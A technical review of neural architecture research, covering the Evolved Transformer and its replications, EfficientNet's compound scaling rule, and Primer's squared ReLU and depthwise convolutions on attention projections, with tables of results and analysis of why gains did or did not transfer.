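The Evolved Transformer differs from the original transformer in 16 settings. To separate their effects, the researchers added each change alone to the original and removed each alone from the Evolved Transformer. Before these modifications, the original had a perplexity of 4.75 and the Evolved Transformer had a perplexity of 4.47.

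| Change | Added to the transformer (4.75) | Removed from the Evolved Transformer (4.47) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth decoder repeat | 4.62 | 4.59 |
| Width-11 convolution in the decoder | 4.67 | 4.55 |
| Width-9 convolution in the encoder | 4.69 | 4.50 |
| Swish in the decoder | 4.73 | 4.51 |
| 16 attention heads instead of 8 | 4.75 | 4.47 |
| Gated linear unit in the encoder | 4.80 | 4.45 |

More depth had the largest effect, followed by the wide convolutions, but no single change accounts for the whole gap. Swish contributed little. Half of the 16 changes helped in both tests, though several of the differences were about as small as the variation between runs.

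The gated linear unit made both models worse. According to So and colleagues, it was there because of the parameter limit. A fourth decoder repeat alone would take the transformer to 69.6 million parameters, above the maximum, so parameters had to be cut elsewhere. The gated linear unit has about half the weights of the attention layer it replaced, which would have made room for the added depth. The researchers suggest reversing such changes where size doesn't matter.

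*The Evolved Transformer* gives no comparable explanation for the convolutions. In *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures*, a post on Google's research blog, So (2019) points out that the branched convolutions arose separately in the encoder and the decoder, and takes this as a sign of the design's strength. This is evidence that the convolutions are useful, but it doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that they handle neighbouring words and leave attention free for distant ones, but the ablations measure only perplexity and can't test this. The hand-designed QANet had already combined depthwise convolutions with self-attention in 2018.

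### Meena

The design's most prominent use was in Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) describes a model with one evolved encoder block and 13 evolved decoder blocks. The model reached a perplexity of 10.2, while the largest ordinary transformer the team trained, with 32 decoder layers, reached 10.7 after the same number of steps. Patterson and colleagues estimate that using the evolved design avoided 48.5 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent emissions in training, about 15 times the emissions of the search.

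### The replication of 2021

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) asked why so few proposed changes to the transformer had caught on. They reimplemented many of these changes in one codebase and tested 51 variants, counting closely related ones separately. The baseline was an encoder–decoder transformer with 223 million parameters. They pretrained each variant to fill in missing spans of web text, then fine-tuned it on language understanding (SuperGLUE), summarisation (XSum) and question answering. They trained a separate model from scratch on English–German translation. With few exceptions, they kept the training settings the same for all variants.

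| Variant | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | SuperGLUE | XSum | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with ReLU | 1.838 | 71.66 | 17.78 | 26.62 |
| GELU | 1.838 | 75.79 | 17.86 | 26.47 |
| Swish | 1.847 | 73.77 | 17.74 | 26.75 |
| Gated MLP, sigmoid | 1.814 | 74.20 | 17.42 | 27.12 |
| Gated MLP, no activation function | 1.798 | 75.34 | 17.97 | 26.53 |
| GEGLU | 1.792 | 75.96 | 18.27 | 26.87 |
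| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.00 | 18.20 | 27.02 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.863 | 73.67 | 10.76 | 26.58 |

The Evolved Transformer had a worse pretraining loss than the baseline and was no better at translation, the task it was evolved on. It beat the baseline on SuperGLUE, but so did most of the variants in the table. Its summarisation score is so far from the others that it may reflect a failed run. Swish alone did not beat ReLU in pretraining, but every gated MLP in the table did, including the one with no activation function.

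This failure to replicate contradicts the original result less than it seems to, because the test used models of about 220 million parameters, a size at which So and colleagues had themselves found a gain of only 0.2 BLEU. Fixed training settings may also have hurt the Evolved Transformer's results, since it did best with a different learning-rate schedule. But the schedule can't fully explain the failure, because the Evolved Transformer still clearly outperformed the original transformer in the ablations, which used the original's preferred schedule, though in a much smaller model.

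Narang and colleagues considered whether faulty reimplementations could explain their results. They contacted the creators of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. Most of the changes that helped were small, added parameters or computation, or were first developed in the same codebase. The team concluded that improvements to the transformer often don't carry over to other implementations and tasks.

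### How the ranking changes with size

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained the Evolved Transformer and other architectures at a range of sizes in a similar set-up. The table gives the original transformer's result first in each pair.

| Size | Parameters | Pretraining loss | SuperGLUE | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16M / 19M | 2.47 / 2.45 | 56.9 / 57.1 | 38.4 / 39.7 |
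| Small | 60M / 79M | 2.02 / 2.04 | 65.3 / 66.2 | 22.7 / 23.7 |
| Base | 223M / 218M | 1.75 / 1.79 | 74.0 / 70.5 | 9.3 / 8.9 |
| Large | 738M / 1.0B | 1.61 / 1.62 | 78.3 / 77.1 | 3.6 / 2.1 |
| XL | 2.9B / 2.2B | 1.49 / 1.55 | 81.5 / 78.3 | 1.3 / 0.8 |

The evolved design was level or slightly ahead on SuperGLUE in the two smallest sizes and behind from the base size up. It had more parameters in the small models, which favors it there, and fewer in the XL model, though it used more computation per step at that size. The large models are the strongest evidence against it, because it had about a third more parameters and still scored lower.

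Tay and colleagues also fitted a line to each architecture's pretraining performance against computation. The Evolved Transformer gained less from added computation than the original transformer, with a slope of 0.44 compared with 0.54. A lower slope doesn't rule a design out, though, because a gated transformer also had a lower slope than the original, at 0.49, and gated MLPs later became standard.

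### Why it disappeared

Both comparisons suggest that the gains didn't transfer, at least to larger encoder–decoder models. The main evidence against this is Meena, which was close in size to Tay's XL models. The evolved design won in Meena by about the same margin as it lost by in Tay's XL comparison. Meena was almost entirely a decoder, and its developers had tuned its settings by hand. The decoder alone had also done better as a language model in So and colleagues' experiments, lowering perplexity from 30.4 to 28.6. Neither replication tested decoder-only models, which later became standard, so the evolved decoder might still have improved them.

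The Evolved Transformer's speed counted against it. According to Patterson and colleagues, a mid-sized version matched the large transformer's translation quality with 1.6 times fewer operations but trained only 1.1 to 1.3 times faster, because the chips completed fewer operations per second on it. In the 2021 replication, it used 11% fewer operations than the baseline but ran 12% slower. Complexity is a weaker explanation for its limited adoption, since Google released the code in 2019 and the Meena team used the design at scale. Many current models also have mixture-of-experts layers, which are complicated too.

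Developers most likely didn't replace the whole transformer block with the Evolved Transformer's because the gain was small and unreliable in large models, and training was slower. Tay and colleagues likewise suggest that the risk of new architectures may explain why most large language models stayed close to the original transformer. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) found similar problems with later proposals. It tested 20 modifications proposed since the 2021 replication, and only two passed a strict statistical test at 1.2 billion parameters. Training with one of those two collapsed at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

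The Evolved Transformer also had a successor from the same lead author, the design in *Primer* (2021). *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that the Evolved Transformer matched the original transformer's quality about 1.3 times faster, and that the Primer design did so 4.2 times faster.

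## EfficientNet: a searched base network and a rule for scaling it

The Evolved Transformer did well at the small sizes used in its search but lost its advantage in larger models. Image researchers had a similar problem, since a search that trains thousands of candidates is practical only for small networks. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) searched for a good small network and then enlarged it by a fixed rule.

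A program found the small network, EfficientNet-B0. Tan and Le wrote the rule for enlarging it, then set the rule's three constants with a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values.

### The base network

B0 takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through stages that shrink the grid and add channels, until a 7-by-7 grid with 320 channels remains. Almost all of the network consists of 16 copies of one type of block, MBConv, which has four steps:

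1. A 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position separately, expands their number sixfold. (The first of the 16 blocks leaves the number unchanged.)
2. A depthwise convolution applies a separate 3×3 or 5×5 filter to each channel.
3. A squeeze-and-excitation step averages each channel over the whole picture, computes a weight for every channel from these averages, and multiplies each channel by its weight.
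4. Another 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels again.

Swish follows the first two convolutions. In one of the later stages, a block expands 192 channels to 1,152 and applies 5×5 filters. The depthwise step has 25 × 1,152 = 28,800 weights, and the two 1×1 convolutions have about 221,000 each. An ordinary 5×5 convolution on 1,152 channels would have 33 million weights.

People had designed all of these pieces. The MBConv block came from MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network for phones, and Tan and Le added squeeze-and-excitation to it. They took the search space from MnasNet, an earlier network found by search. The program chose B0's details, such as filter sizes, channel counts and the number of blocks in each stage. It probably did not choose Swish, which an earlier search had found, because Tan and Le list Swish among their training settings.

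The search maximised the following score:

accuracy × (operations / 400 million)^(−0.07)

Doubling the operations multiplies the score by 2^(−0.07), or about 0.95, so a candidate with twice the operations had to be about 5% more accurate in relative terms to score the same. The MnasNet search had measured running time on real phones. Tan and Le counted operations instead because they were not targeting particular hardware, and this choice later caused problems.

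### The rule and its constants

The rule increases depth (the number of layers), width (the number of channels) and resolution (the side length of the input image in pixels) together.

depth = α^φ, width = β^φ, resolution = γ^φ

α · β² · γ² ≈ 2, with α, β and γ all at least 1

The user picks φ according to the available computing power. Under the constraint, each increase of φ by one roughly doubles the computation. Width and resolution are squared in the constraint because doubling either one quadruples the computation in a convolution, while doubling the number of layers only doubles it. Doubling the number of channels gives twice as many outputs, each computed from twice as many inputs. Doubling the side length of the image gives a grid with four times as many positions.

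A depthwise convolution is an exception, since its number of multiplications grows only in proportion to the width. But the 1×1 convolutions account for about 94% of the multiplications in the three convolutions of the block above, so the approximation holds well enough.

Tan and Le set φ = 1 and searched for the best constants on B0. They got α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15, which makes α · β² · γ² about 1.92. At φ = 3, depth grows by a factor of 1.73, width by 1.33 and resolution by 1.52. Computation grows by a factor of about 7.1, slightly less than the nominal 8.

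The larger models are named B1 to B7, but these numbers don't always match φ. B3 uses only 4.6 times as many operations as B0, too few for φ = 3. B7 uses 95 times as many and has a resolution of 600 pixels, both of which fit φ = 7.

### ImageNet results

The table compares some of the models with earlier networks of similar accuracy. NASNet-A also came from a search.

| Network | Accuracy | Parameters | Operations |
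|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.1% | 5.3M | 0.39B |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 26M | 4.1B |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.6% | 12M | 1.8B |
| ResNeXt-101 | 80.9% | 84M | 32B |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.9% | 19M | 4.2B |
| NASNet-A | 82.7% | 89M | 24B |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.3% | 66M | 37B |
| GPipe | 84.3% | 557M | not given |

EfficientNet-B7 matched the best earlier result, from GPipe, with 8.4 times fewer parameters. It classified an image in 3.1 seconds on one processor core, while GPipe took 19 seconds.

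Some of EfficientNet's advantage over older networks came from better training. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) raised the accuracy of a ResNet-200 from 79.0% to 82.2% with newer training methods alone. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2020) retrained EfficientNets with a short, plain procedure, and the error of B5 rose from 16.7% to 21.5%, slightly worse than the smaller B4. This procedure put large networks at a disadvantage because they need more protection against overfitting. *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling* (Dollár, Singh and Girshick, 2021) used a stronger procedure and replicated the original 16.7% error for B5.

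Tan and Le tested the scaling rule separately from the base network by enlarging four networks until each used roughly four times its original computation. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Base network | Original | Depth only | Width only | Resolution only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3 | 79.0 | 78.9 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
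| MobileNetV2 | 72.0 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 77.4 |
| MobileNetV1 | 70.6 | not tested | 74.2 | 72.7 | 75.6 |

Enlarging all three dimensions together beat enlarging the best single dimension every time, by 2.0 points for B0 and by 0.6 to 1.4 points for the others.

### Why the rule works

Tan and Le's intuition is that a larger picture spreads each object over more pixels, so the network needs more layers before one unit can take in the whole object, and more channels to represent the finer detail. They show heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to a classification. The network enlarged in all three dimensions highlights more of the relevant object than the others do. This is weak evidence for the intuition, because the maps cover only a few pictures and that network was also about two points more accurate.

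Dollár and colleagues found that the constants nearly match an even split of the added computation among depth, width and resolution. When computation doubles, an even split multiplies depth by the cube root of 2, or 1.26, and width and resolution each by the sixth root of 2, or 1.12. The published values are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15. Networks scaled by the even split came close to the originals in both accuracy and speed, so the grid search had added little.

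The extra computation doesn't have to be split evenly either. Dollár and colleagues varied width's share from a third upwards. Accuracy barely changed until width received all the extra computation, and then it fell clearly. A rough grid search on a small network could work because the exact proportions hardly affect accuracy. The result doesn't show why scaling several dimensions together helps.

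The proportions do affect speed. On graphics processors, a scaled network's running time depends mostly on how many values its layers output, because moving these values through memory takes longer than the arithmetic. That number grows in proportion to depth and width but with the square of resolution. For the same added computation, widening a network produces the fewest new values. Dollár and colleagues scaled B0 to 4.1 billion operations, giving width 80% of the increase. The resulting network trained in 11.1 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 19.2 for B4. After the longest training, its error was 17.4%, compared with 17.3% for B4, but it had nearly twice as many parameters.

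### Later corrections

Resolution proved the weakest part of the rule. Bello and colleagues trained ResNets with many combinations of depth, width and resolution, and gained little from images larger than 320 pixels. They then improved the trade-off between speed and accuracy in EfficientNets by reducing only their resolution. Radosavovic and colleagues developed the RegNet family by sampling and comparing hundreds of networks at a time, and found that a fixed resolution of 224 pixels worked best, even for networks that needed a lot of computation.

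The evidence on depth is less clear. The best RegNets had about 20 blocks at every level of computation, which contradicts a rule that keeps adding layers. But Radosavovic and colleagues trained these networks for only 25 passes through the data, and for 100 in a follow-up test. Bello and colleagues found that widening a network works better than deepening it after 10 passes, that results are mixed after 100, and that deepening works clearly better after 350. Short training may therefore partly explain the stable depth of RegNets. Bello and colleagues make a similar criticism of EfficientNet, whose constants came from one small network and may not suit large ones.

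Operation counts also predicted speed poorly. A rescaled ResNet with 1.8 times as many operations as B6 matched its 84.0% accuracy and trained 2.7 times faster on Google's TPU chips. Depthwise convolutions do little arithmetic for each value they fetch from memory, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Under equal training, EfficientNets were still more accurate than RegNets at low operation counts, but they were less accurate at higher ones, and the larger EfficientNets ran up to five times slower.

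In *EfficientNetV2*, Tan and Le (2021) accepted much of this. They capped images at 480 pixels and added more layers to the later stages instead of enlarging every stage equally. Dollár and colleagues had also seen a problem with equal enlargement, since networks optimised directly at 4 billion operations had fewer blocks in the last stage than scaled ones and were slightly more accurate.

Tan and Le also tested where depthwise convolutions were worth using. They replaced the expansion and depthwise steps of B4 with one ordinary 3×3 convolution, first in the early stages and then in all of them.

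| Version of B4 | Parameters | Operations | Accuracy | Pictures per second, per TPU core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise throughout | 19.3M | 4.5B | 82.8% | 262 |
| Ordinary convolution in early stages | 20.0M | 7.5B | 83.1% | 362 |
| Ordinary convolution throughout | 132.0M | 34.4B | 81.7% | 254 |

An ordinary convolution adds few parameters in early layers, which have few channels, but many in later layers. A new search scored training time and parameter count as well as accuracy, and it produced a network that mixes the two block types. The network mostly uses 3×3 filters instead of 5×5 ones, with more layers to make up for the smaller filters.

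### Swish and depthwise convolution together

Radosavovic and colleagues compared Swish with ReLU in RegNets, which use group convolutions, where each filter reads a small group of channels. Swish did better at 400 million operations, but ReLU did better at 6.4 billion. When they reduced each group to one channel, making the convolutions depthwise, Swish did much better than ReLU. They concluded that Swish and depthwise convolution work well together, but that "the underlying reason is not at all clear".

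EfficientNet uses both components, so part of its accuracy may come from a combination that nobody chose for a known reason. However, Dollár and colleagues later built RegNetZ with Swish and group convolutions that are not depthwise, and it had the lowest error of the families they scaled, up to 16 billion operations. Its blocks differ from the earlier ones in other ways too, so the comparison does not show what Swish contributed.

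### Scaling the shape of transformers

EfficientNet's rule did influence at least one study of transformers. Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Getting ViT in Shape*, write that their analysis "draws inspiration from" the scaling method of EfficientNet and the earlier MobileNet. They studied vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them like tokens, and asked how a model's shape should change as computation t grows. For each dimension they fitted a power law:

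best size ∝ t^s

The exponent s was about 0.45 for depth, 0.22 for width and 0.6 for the number of neurons in each MLP layer. MLP layers should therefore grow fastest and the residual stream slowest.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues departed from EfficientNet's method by estimating each exponent from a series of models, instead of reusing the best ratios from one small network, and by counting the length of training as part of the computation. They also kept the patch size fixed, so they didn't optimise image resolution, the most criticised part of the EfficientNet rule. Their model with 428 million parameters reached 90.3% on ImageNet, while an earlier one with about a billion parameters and the same training computation reached 90.2%. The new shape did less well at labelling every pixel of a picture, so it may not be best for all tasks.

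*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) compares its findings with EfficientNet's and concludes that width and depth should grow in proportion in language models. EfficientNet's constants instead make width grow roughly as the square root of depth, since ln 1.1 / ln 1.2 is about 0.52. More recently, *The Depth Delusion* (2026) argues that width and depth have different scaling exponents and that transformers should be wider, not deeper. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also treats depth separately, but cites recent theory of scaling laws as the precedent for doing so. The shared interest in width and depth is not evidence that language models inherited EfficientNet's rule.

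### What the filters learn

A few studies have looked inside EfficientNets, mostly at the depthwise filters, which are unusually easy to inspect because each is a 3×3 or 5×5 grid of numbers applied to a single channel. *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) reports that in layers that shrink the image, the depthwise filters of EfficientNets and several similar networks usually resemble a Gaussian blur. This makes sense because shrinking an image without first blurring it can turn fine detail into false patterns. The researchers suggest replacing the learned filters in those layers with fixed blur filters.

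*WeightScale* (2021) tracked how much the weights of EfficientNet-B4 changed during training and grouped layers with similar patterns of change, treating depthwise and 1×1 layers separately. This analysis describes how the network learns but not what its layers compute.

*Depthwise Convolution is All You Need for Learning Multiple Visual Domains* (2019) compared units in a modified ResNet-26 with a set of labelled visual concepts. Units in the depthwise layers matched objects and object parts, while units in the 1×1 layers matched only textures. The pattern may differ in EfficientNet because its blocks widen the channels before the depthwise step and reweight them after it.

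## Primer and the squared ReLU

The search behind the Evolved Transformer chose among ready-made layers, such as attention and convolution. In *Primer* (2021), David So and five colleagues at Google, including Quoc Le, instead evolved short programs made of much smaller pieces, the basic operations in Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow. The winning program changed the transformer in many ways, but most of the gain came from squaring the output of ReLU and adding short depthwise convolutions to the queries, keys and values of attention.

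### Evolving a program

Each candidate was a program for one decoder block of a language model. Each instruction in the program applied one of 39 operations, or another part of the program, to earlier results. The operations included addition, multiplication, squaring, sines, the maximum of a number and a constant, matrix multiplication and several convolutions. A program could build attention from these operations, although attention was not on the list. ReLU took one instruction, the maximum of x and 0.

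With so much freedom, most programs were useless. Among random programs as long as the transformer's, 78% failed numerically within five minutes of training. The researchers therefore started the search from copies of the transformer. The search kept 100 candidates at a time and made each new one by applying one random mutation to an existing one:

- delete an instruction
- insert a new instruction
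- delete one instruction and insert another
- change one field of an instruction, such as its input
- swap two instructions
- change a constant or a width that several instructions share

Adding one instruction to ReLU, a squaring step after the maximum, turns it into squared ReLU. This probably made squared ReLU easy for the search to find.

The search scored each design by its perplexity on LM1B, a standard text collection, after a fixed training time. The Evolved Transformer's search had instead fixed the number of training steps, which didn't penalize slow designs. With time fixed, a design that took longer per step had to learn more from each step to score as well. The researchers wanted the best model after 24 hours on a TPU v2 chip, but stopped training at seven hours to save computation. Four hurdles, each passing about half of the candidates, stopped weaker ones early and cut the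 average training time to 68 minutes. The search tested about 25,000 candidates and used 1,146 chip-days, somewhat less than the Evolved Transformer's 1,360.

### How people simplified the winner

The winning program also had a modified normalisation step, shared weights between queries and keys, and a multiplication by −1.12 that made no difference. To find the useful changes, the researchers individually added each one to the transformer and removed each one from Primer, in two separate codebases. Three changes helped in every test. One of them, a much wider MLP layer, was less effective in larger models, so they recommended the other two. A transformer with only these two changes, called Primer-EZ, did about as well as the full design.

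The researchers also seem to have tidied the activation function. The listing of the winning program contains just two constants, −1.12 and −0.57, so its max operation apparently cut off inputs somewhat below zero. Squaring would then turn every strongly negative input into the same positive number. The researchers' version cuts off at zero, so it outputs exactly zero for all negative inputs.

### Savings in training

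The table shows the factor by which each design reduced the computation needed to reach the baseline's final perplexity. The last column is for a transformer improved by hand with SwiGLU and a simpler normalisation.

| Parameters | Baseline | Primer | Hand-improved transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35M | Transformer with ReLU | 1.7 to 2.1 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| 110M | Transformer with ReLU | 1.9 | 1.6 |
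| 537M | Original T5 design | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 1.9B | Transformer with GELU | 3 | not tested |

The 4.2 ratio is the best-known figure, but much of it comes from comparing Primer with an old baseline. The hand-improved model reached the same perplexity in 4,600 chip-hours and Primer in 3,800, a saving of 17%. The gap widened with longer training, and Primer matched the hand-improved model's final perplexity in half the time. *Primer* explains that the ratio at a fixed model size grows with training because both learning curves flatten. It warns that anyone could inflate the ratio by training the baseline for too long, so the researchers copied T5's published settings.

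The 1.9-billion-parameter models were tested on 27 tasks, with one worked example for each. Primer used a third of the baseline's computation and did significantly better on five tasks and worse on one.

The claimed power law concerns models of 23 to 385 million parameters. For each design, the loss fell with training computation c as:

loss = a · c^(−k)

The curves for Primer and the transformer had nearly the same k, so Primer needed less computation by a constant factor b. The amount saved is s = c(1 − 1/b), and substituting this gives:

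loss = a · (1 − 1/b)^k · s^(−k)

The savings therefore follow a power law only because the computation does. If b is 2, Primer saves 50 units from a budget of 100 and 5,000 from a budget of 10,000, so the ratio stays the same. The law doesn't predict that Primer's relative advantage grows with model size, and it was fitted only to models far smaller than today's.

*Primer* also includes the decoder-only test of the Evolved Transformer that the two replications lacked. With 110 million parameters, the Evolved Transformer reached a perplexity of 19.37 after a million steps, compared with 19.82 for the ordinary transformer. But it had more layers and ran more slowly, so its advantage disappeared when both models used equal computation (19.84 against 19.82). This supports the view that slowness was a large part of its problem.

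Outside decoder-only models, Primer's advantage was small. In an encoder–decoder model that filled in missing text, a Primer-EZ decoder had a loss of 1.787, compared with 1.792 for the hand-improved transformer. The researchers ran this comparison only once.

### What squaring does

Squared ReLU and its gradient are:

f(x) = max(0, x)²

f′(x) = 2 · max(0, x)

| Input | ReLU | GELU | Swish | Squared ReLU |
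|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 3.93 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 100 |

Doubling a positive input doubles the output of ReLU but quadruples the output of squared ReLU. The slope of squared ReLU also keeps growing with the input. At an input of 10 it is 20, while the other three functions have a slope of about 1. Near zero, squared ReLU is flatter than ReLU and has no corner, because its slope rises gradually from zero.

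Squared ReLU, like ReLU, has zero slope for negative inputs, so a neuron can still get stuck, or "die". *Aurora* (2026), a paper on optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes), describes squared-ReLU models in which many neurons died early and never recovered. This happened with the Muon optimizer but not with a modified version of it. SwiGLU models behaved in much the same way, so squared ReLU was not the main cause.

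Researchers had studied powers of ReLU before, though the Primer team knew of no earlier use in transformers. The best evidence for squared ReLU by itself comes from Synthesizer, a transformer variant with attention that takes less computation. Changing only its ReLU to squared ReLU cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0.

### Squared ReLU as a gated neuron

ReGLU is a gated MLP that uses ReLU on one of its two readings. For a neuron with gate weights g and input weights w, the activation is:

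max(0, g · x) · (w · x)

If g and w are the same vector, both readings equal z, and the activation is max(0, z) · z. This is z² when z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is squared ReLU. The Primer team concluded that squared ReLU probably captures the benefits of gated layers with fewer parameters per neuron.

The identity is exact, but it explains only part of the benefit. It shows that a squared-ReLU layer can multiply features, as a gated layer can. For two features a and b, one neuron can compute max(0, a + b)² and another max(0, −a − b)², which add up to (a + b)². Another pair gives (a − b)², and the difference between the two squares is 4ab. Four squared-ReLU neurons can therefore compute a product exactly, while ReGLU needs two. An ordinary ReLU layer can only approximate the product with a piecewise linear function.

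However, setting g equal to w removes a gated neuron's main freedom, which is to use one direction in the stream to control how strongly the neuron responds to another. It also rules out negative activations, which a ReGLU neuron can have. If gated layers do well because their neurons read two separate directions, squared ReLU must do well for some other reason.

The 2021 replication by Narang and colleagues is consistent with a role for multiplication, since a gated MLP with no activation function had a lower loss than an MLP with ReLU. But a sigmoid gate also beat ReLU, although its output grows only linearly for large inputs, so quadratic growth can't be the whole explanation. The comparison with ReGLU also doesn't explain why gated layers train better.

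### Is it better than SwiGLU?

In the Primer team's experiments, squared ReLU beat both ReGLU and SwiGLU, but later results are less favourable. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with the same data and settings for each activation function. Squared ReLU lagged slightly behind the gated functions midway through training but finished at about the same level, while plain ReLU was worse throughout.

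In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU in six models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU had the lower loss in all six, and its advantage in training loss grew from 0.4% in the smallest model to 1.0% in the largest. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, but they estimate that it would still speed up training by 15% to 20% overall. These were mixture-of-experts models that keep their weights and activations at a fixed length, so the result may not carry over to ordinary transformers. The test is still much larger than the Primer team's and counts against their claim that squared ReLU gives better quality than gated layers.

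### Where squared ReLU is in use

NVIDIA has used squared ReLU more consistently than any other large developer covered here. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report*, list it among their design choices without giving a reason. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) specifies it for a model more than 20 times larger. NVIDIA kept it in Nemotron 3 Nano, and Loshchilov and Ginsburg, also at NVIDIA, describe it as part of the Nemotron 3 architecture. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a scaled-up version of Nano's architecture, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes one with 550 billion parameters.

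The models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) start from the trained weights of Nemotron 3 Super and Nano. They very likely keep those models' squared ReLU, because changing the activation function would disrupt weights trained with it.

RWKV, a family of recurrent language models, combines squared ReLU with a gate of its own. *The Evolution of RWKV* (2024) gives this formula for the part that corresponds to an MLP layer:

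output = σ(W_r x) ⊙ (W_v · max(0, W_k x)²)

The sigmoid gate acts on the layer's output rather than on each neuron separately. The pseudocode in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) still squares the ReLU.

*BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that squared ReLU is also used in Modded-NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Like Primer's search, the contest rewards quality for a given training time at a small scale, so success there is good evidence for small models but little evidence for large ones.

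*Q-Sparse* (2024) puts squared ReLU inside a gated layer to make more activations zero. The squared ReLU multiplies a second linear projection of the input, so the output grows with the cube of the input.

### Exact zeros

The zeros that ReLU and its square produce are a second reason to use them, besides training speed. A neuron with zero activation adds nothing to the residual stream, so a computer can skip it. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) reports that fine-tuning several language models with ReLU instead of GELU or Swish hardly changed their accuracy but let them run with much less computation. In *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity*, Haziza and colleagues (2025) used the zeros of squared ReLU to speed up training as well, on chips that can skip two of every four values.

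Zhu and colleagues measured the share of activations that were zero in two squared-ReLU models. The share rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82% in the 162-million-parameter Modded-NanoGPT, though nothing in the training objective encouraged this. It averaged 92.7% in NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H and barely varied between batches of text.

Squaring ReLU's output widens the gap between weak and strong activations without creating any new zeros. Activations of 0.1 and 3 differ by a factor of 30 before squaring and 900 after, so a few strong neurons account for more of the layer's output. Zhang and colleagues measured this by removing the weakest 95% of neuron outputs. With squared ReLU, the sum of the removed outputs was about 20% as long as the layer's full output vector, roughly half the figure for ReLU or ReGLU.

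Exact zeros reduce the number of neurons a researcher has to examine. In a squared-ReLU layer of 10,000 neurons where 92.7% of activations are zero, about 730 neurons contribute to a typical token. The other 9,270 already output zero, so ablating them to zero would change nothing, and they don't need to be tested for that token.

Swish and GELU don't allow this, because they multiply x by σ(x) or Φ(x), which are positive for every finite input. The product is therefore zero only when x is zero. At an input of −5, Swish still gives about −0.03. One such contribution hardly matters, but thousands might add up, so an interpreter has to choose a threshold and check what is discarded. This often works in practice, and Zhang and colleagues could drop many weak neuron outputs in a SwiGLU model with little loss in performance.

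Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks to predict which neurons would be active, and the predictions were more accurate for ReLU and squared ReLU than for the gated functions. This makes it easier to skip inactive neurons, but neither this experiment nor the counts by Zhu and colleagues show what any neuron responds to. A neuron that is inactive on 93% of tokens may still be polysemantic, as many ReLU neurons in Bricken and colleagues' small model were.

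## Depthwise convolutions on queries, keys and values

Primer's other main change is to add a depthwise convolution of width 3 after each of the query, key and value projections in the attention layer. In an ordinary transformer, the query, key and value at a position come only from the residual stream at that position. The convolution also mixes in the projections from the two previous positions. In each channel, the weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ apply to the current position, the one before it and the one before that.

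Suppose one channel of the keys has the values 2, 0, 4 and 1 at four successive tokens, and the filter's weights are 0.5 for the current token, 1 for the previous token and −0.5 for the one before that. At the third token the filter gives 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 0 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and at the fourth it gives 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 4.5. If the weights are 0, 1 and 0 instead, the output is 0, 2, 0, 4, which is the original channel shifted one position later. Much of the later explanation depends on this special case.

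### What the search chose and how much it helped

The researchers had included depthwise convolutions of widths 3, 7, 15 and 31 in the list of operations, so the search chose only the filter's width and placement. The winning program computed its queries from the already filtered keys. This sharing generally hurt performance, so the researchers gave the queries their own projection and filter.

*Primer* tests the convolutions alone on the search task, using models of about 35 million parameters. Speedup is the factor by which a change reduces the computation needed to match the ordinary transformer.

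| Model | Perplexity | Training steps per second | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 35.44 ± 0.30 | 22.4 | – |
| With convolutions after the projections | 34.26 ± 0.12 | 21.0 | 1.76 |
| With separable convolutions | 34.34 ± 0.10 | 21.0 | 1.54 |
| With convolutions and squared ReLU (Primer-EZ) | 33.53 ± 0.09 | 21.0 | 2.34 |

Adding only the convolutions gave about 60% of Primer-EZ's improvement in perplexity, but made each training step take 7% longer. The researchers found that separable convolutions, which reverse Primer's order of mixing and filtering, were less effective, but the difference in perplexity is smaller than the variation between runs. Wider filters and ordinary convolutions gave no improvement and sometimes made results worse.

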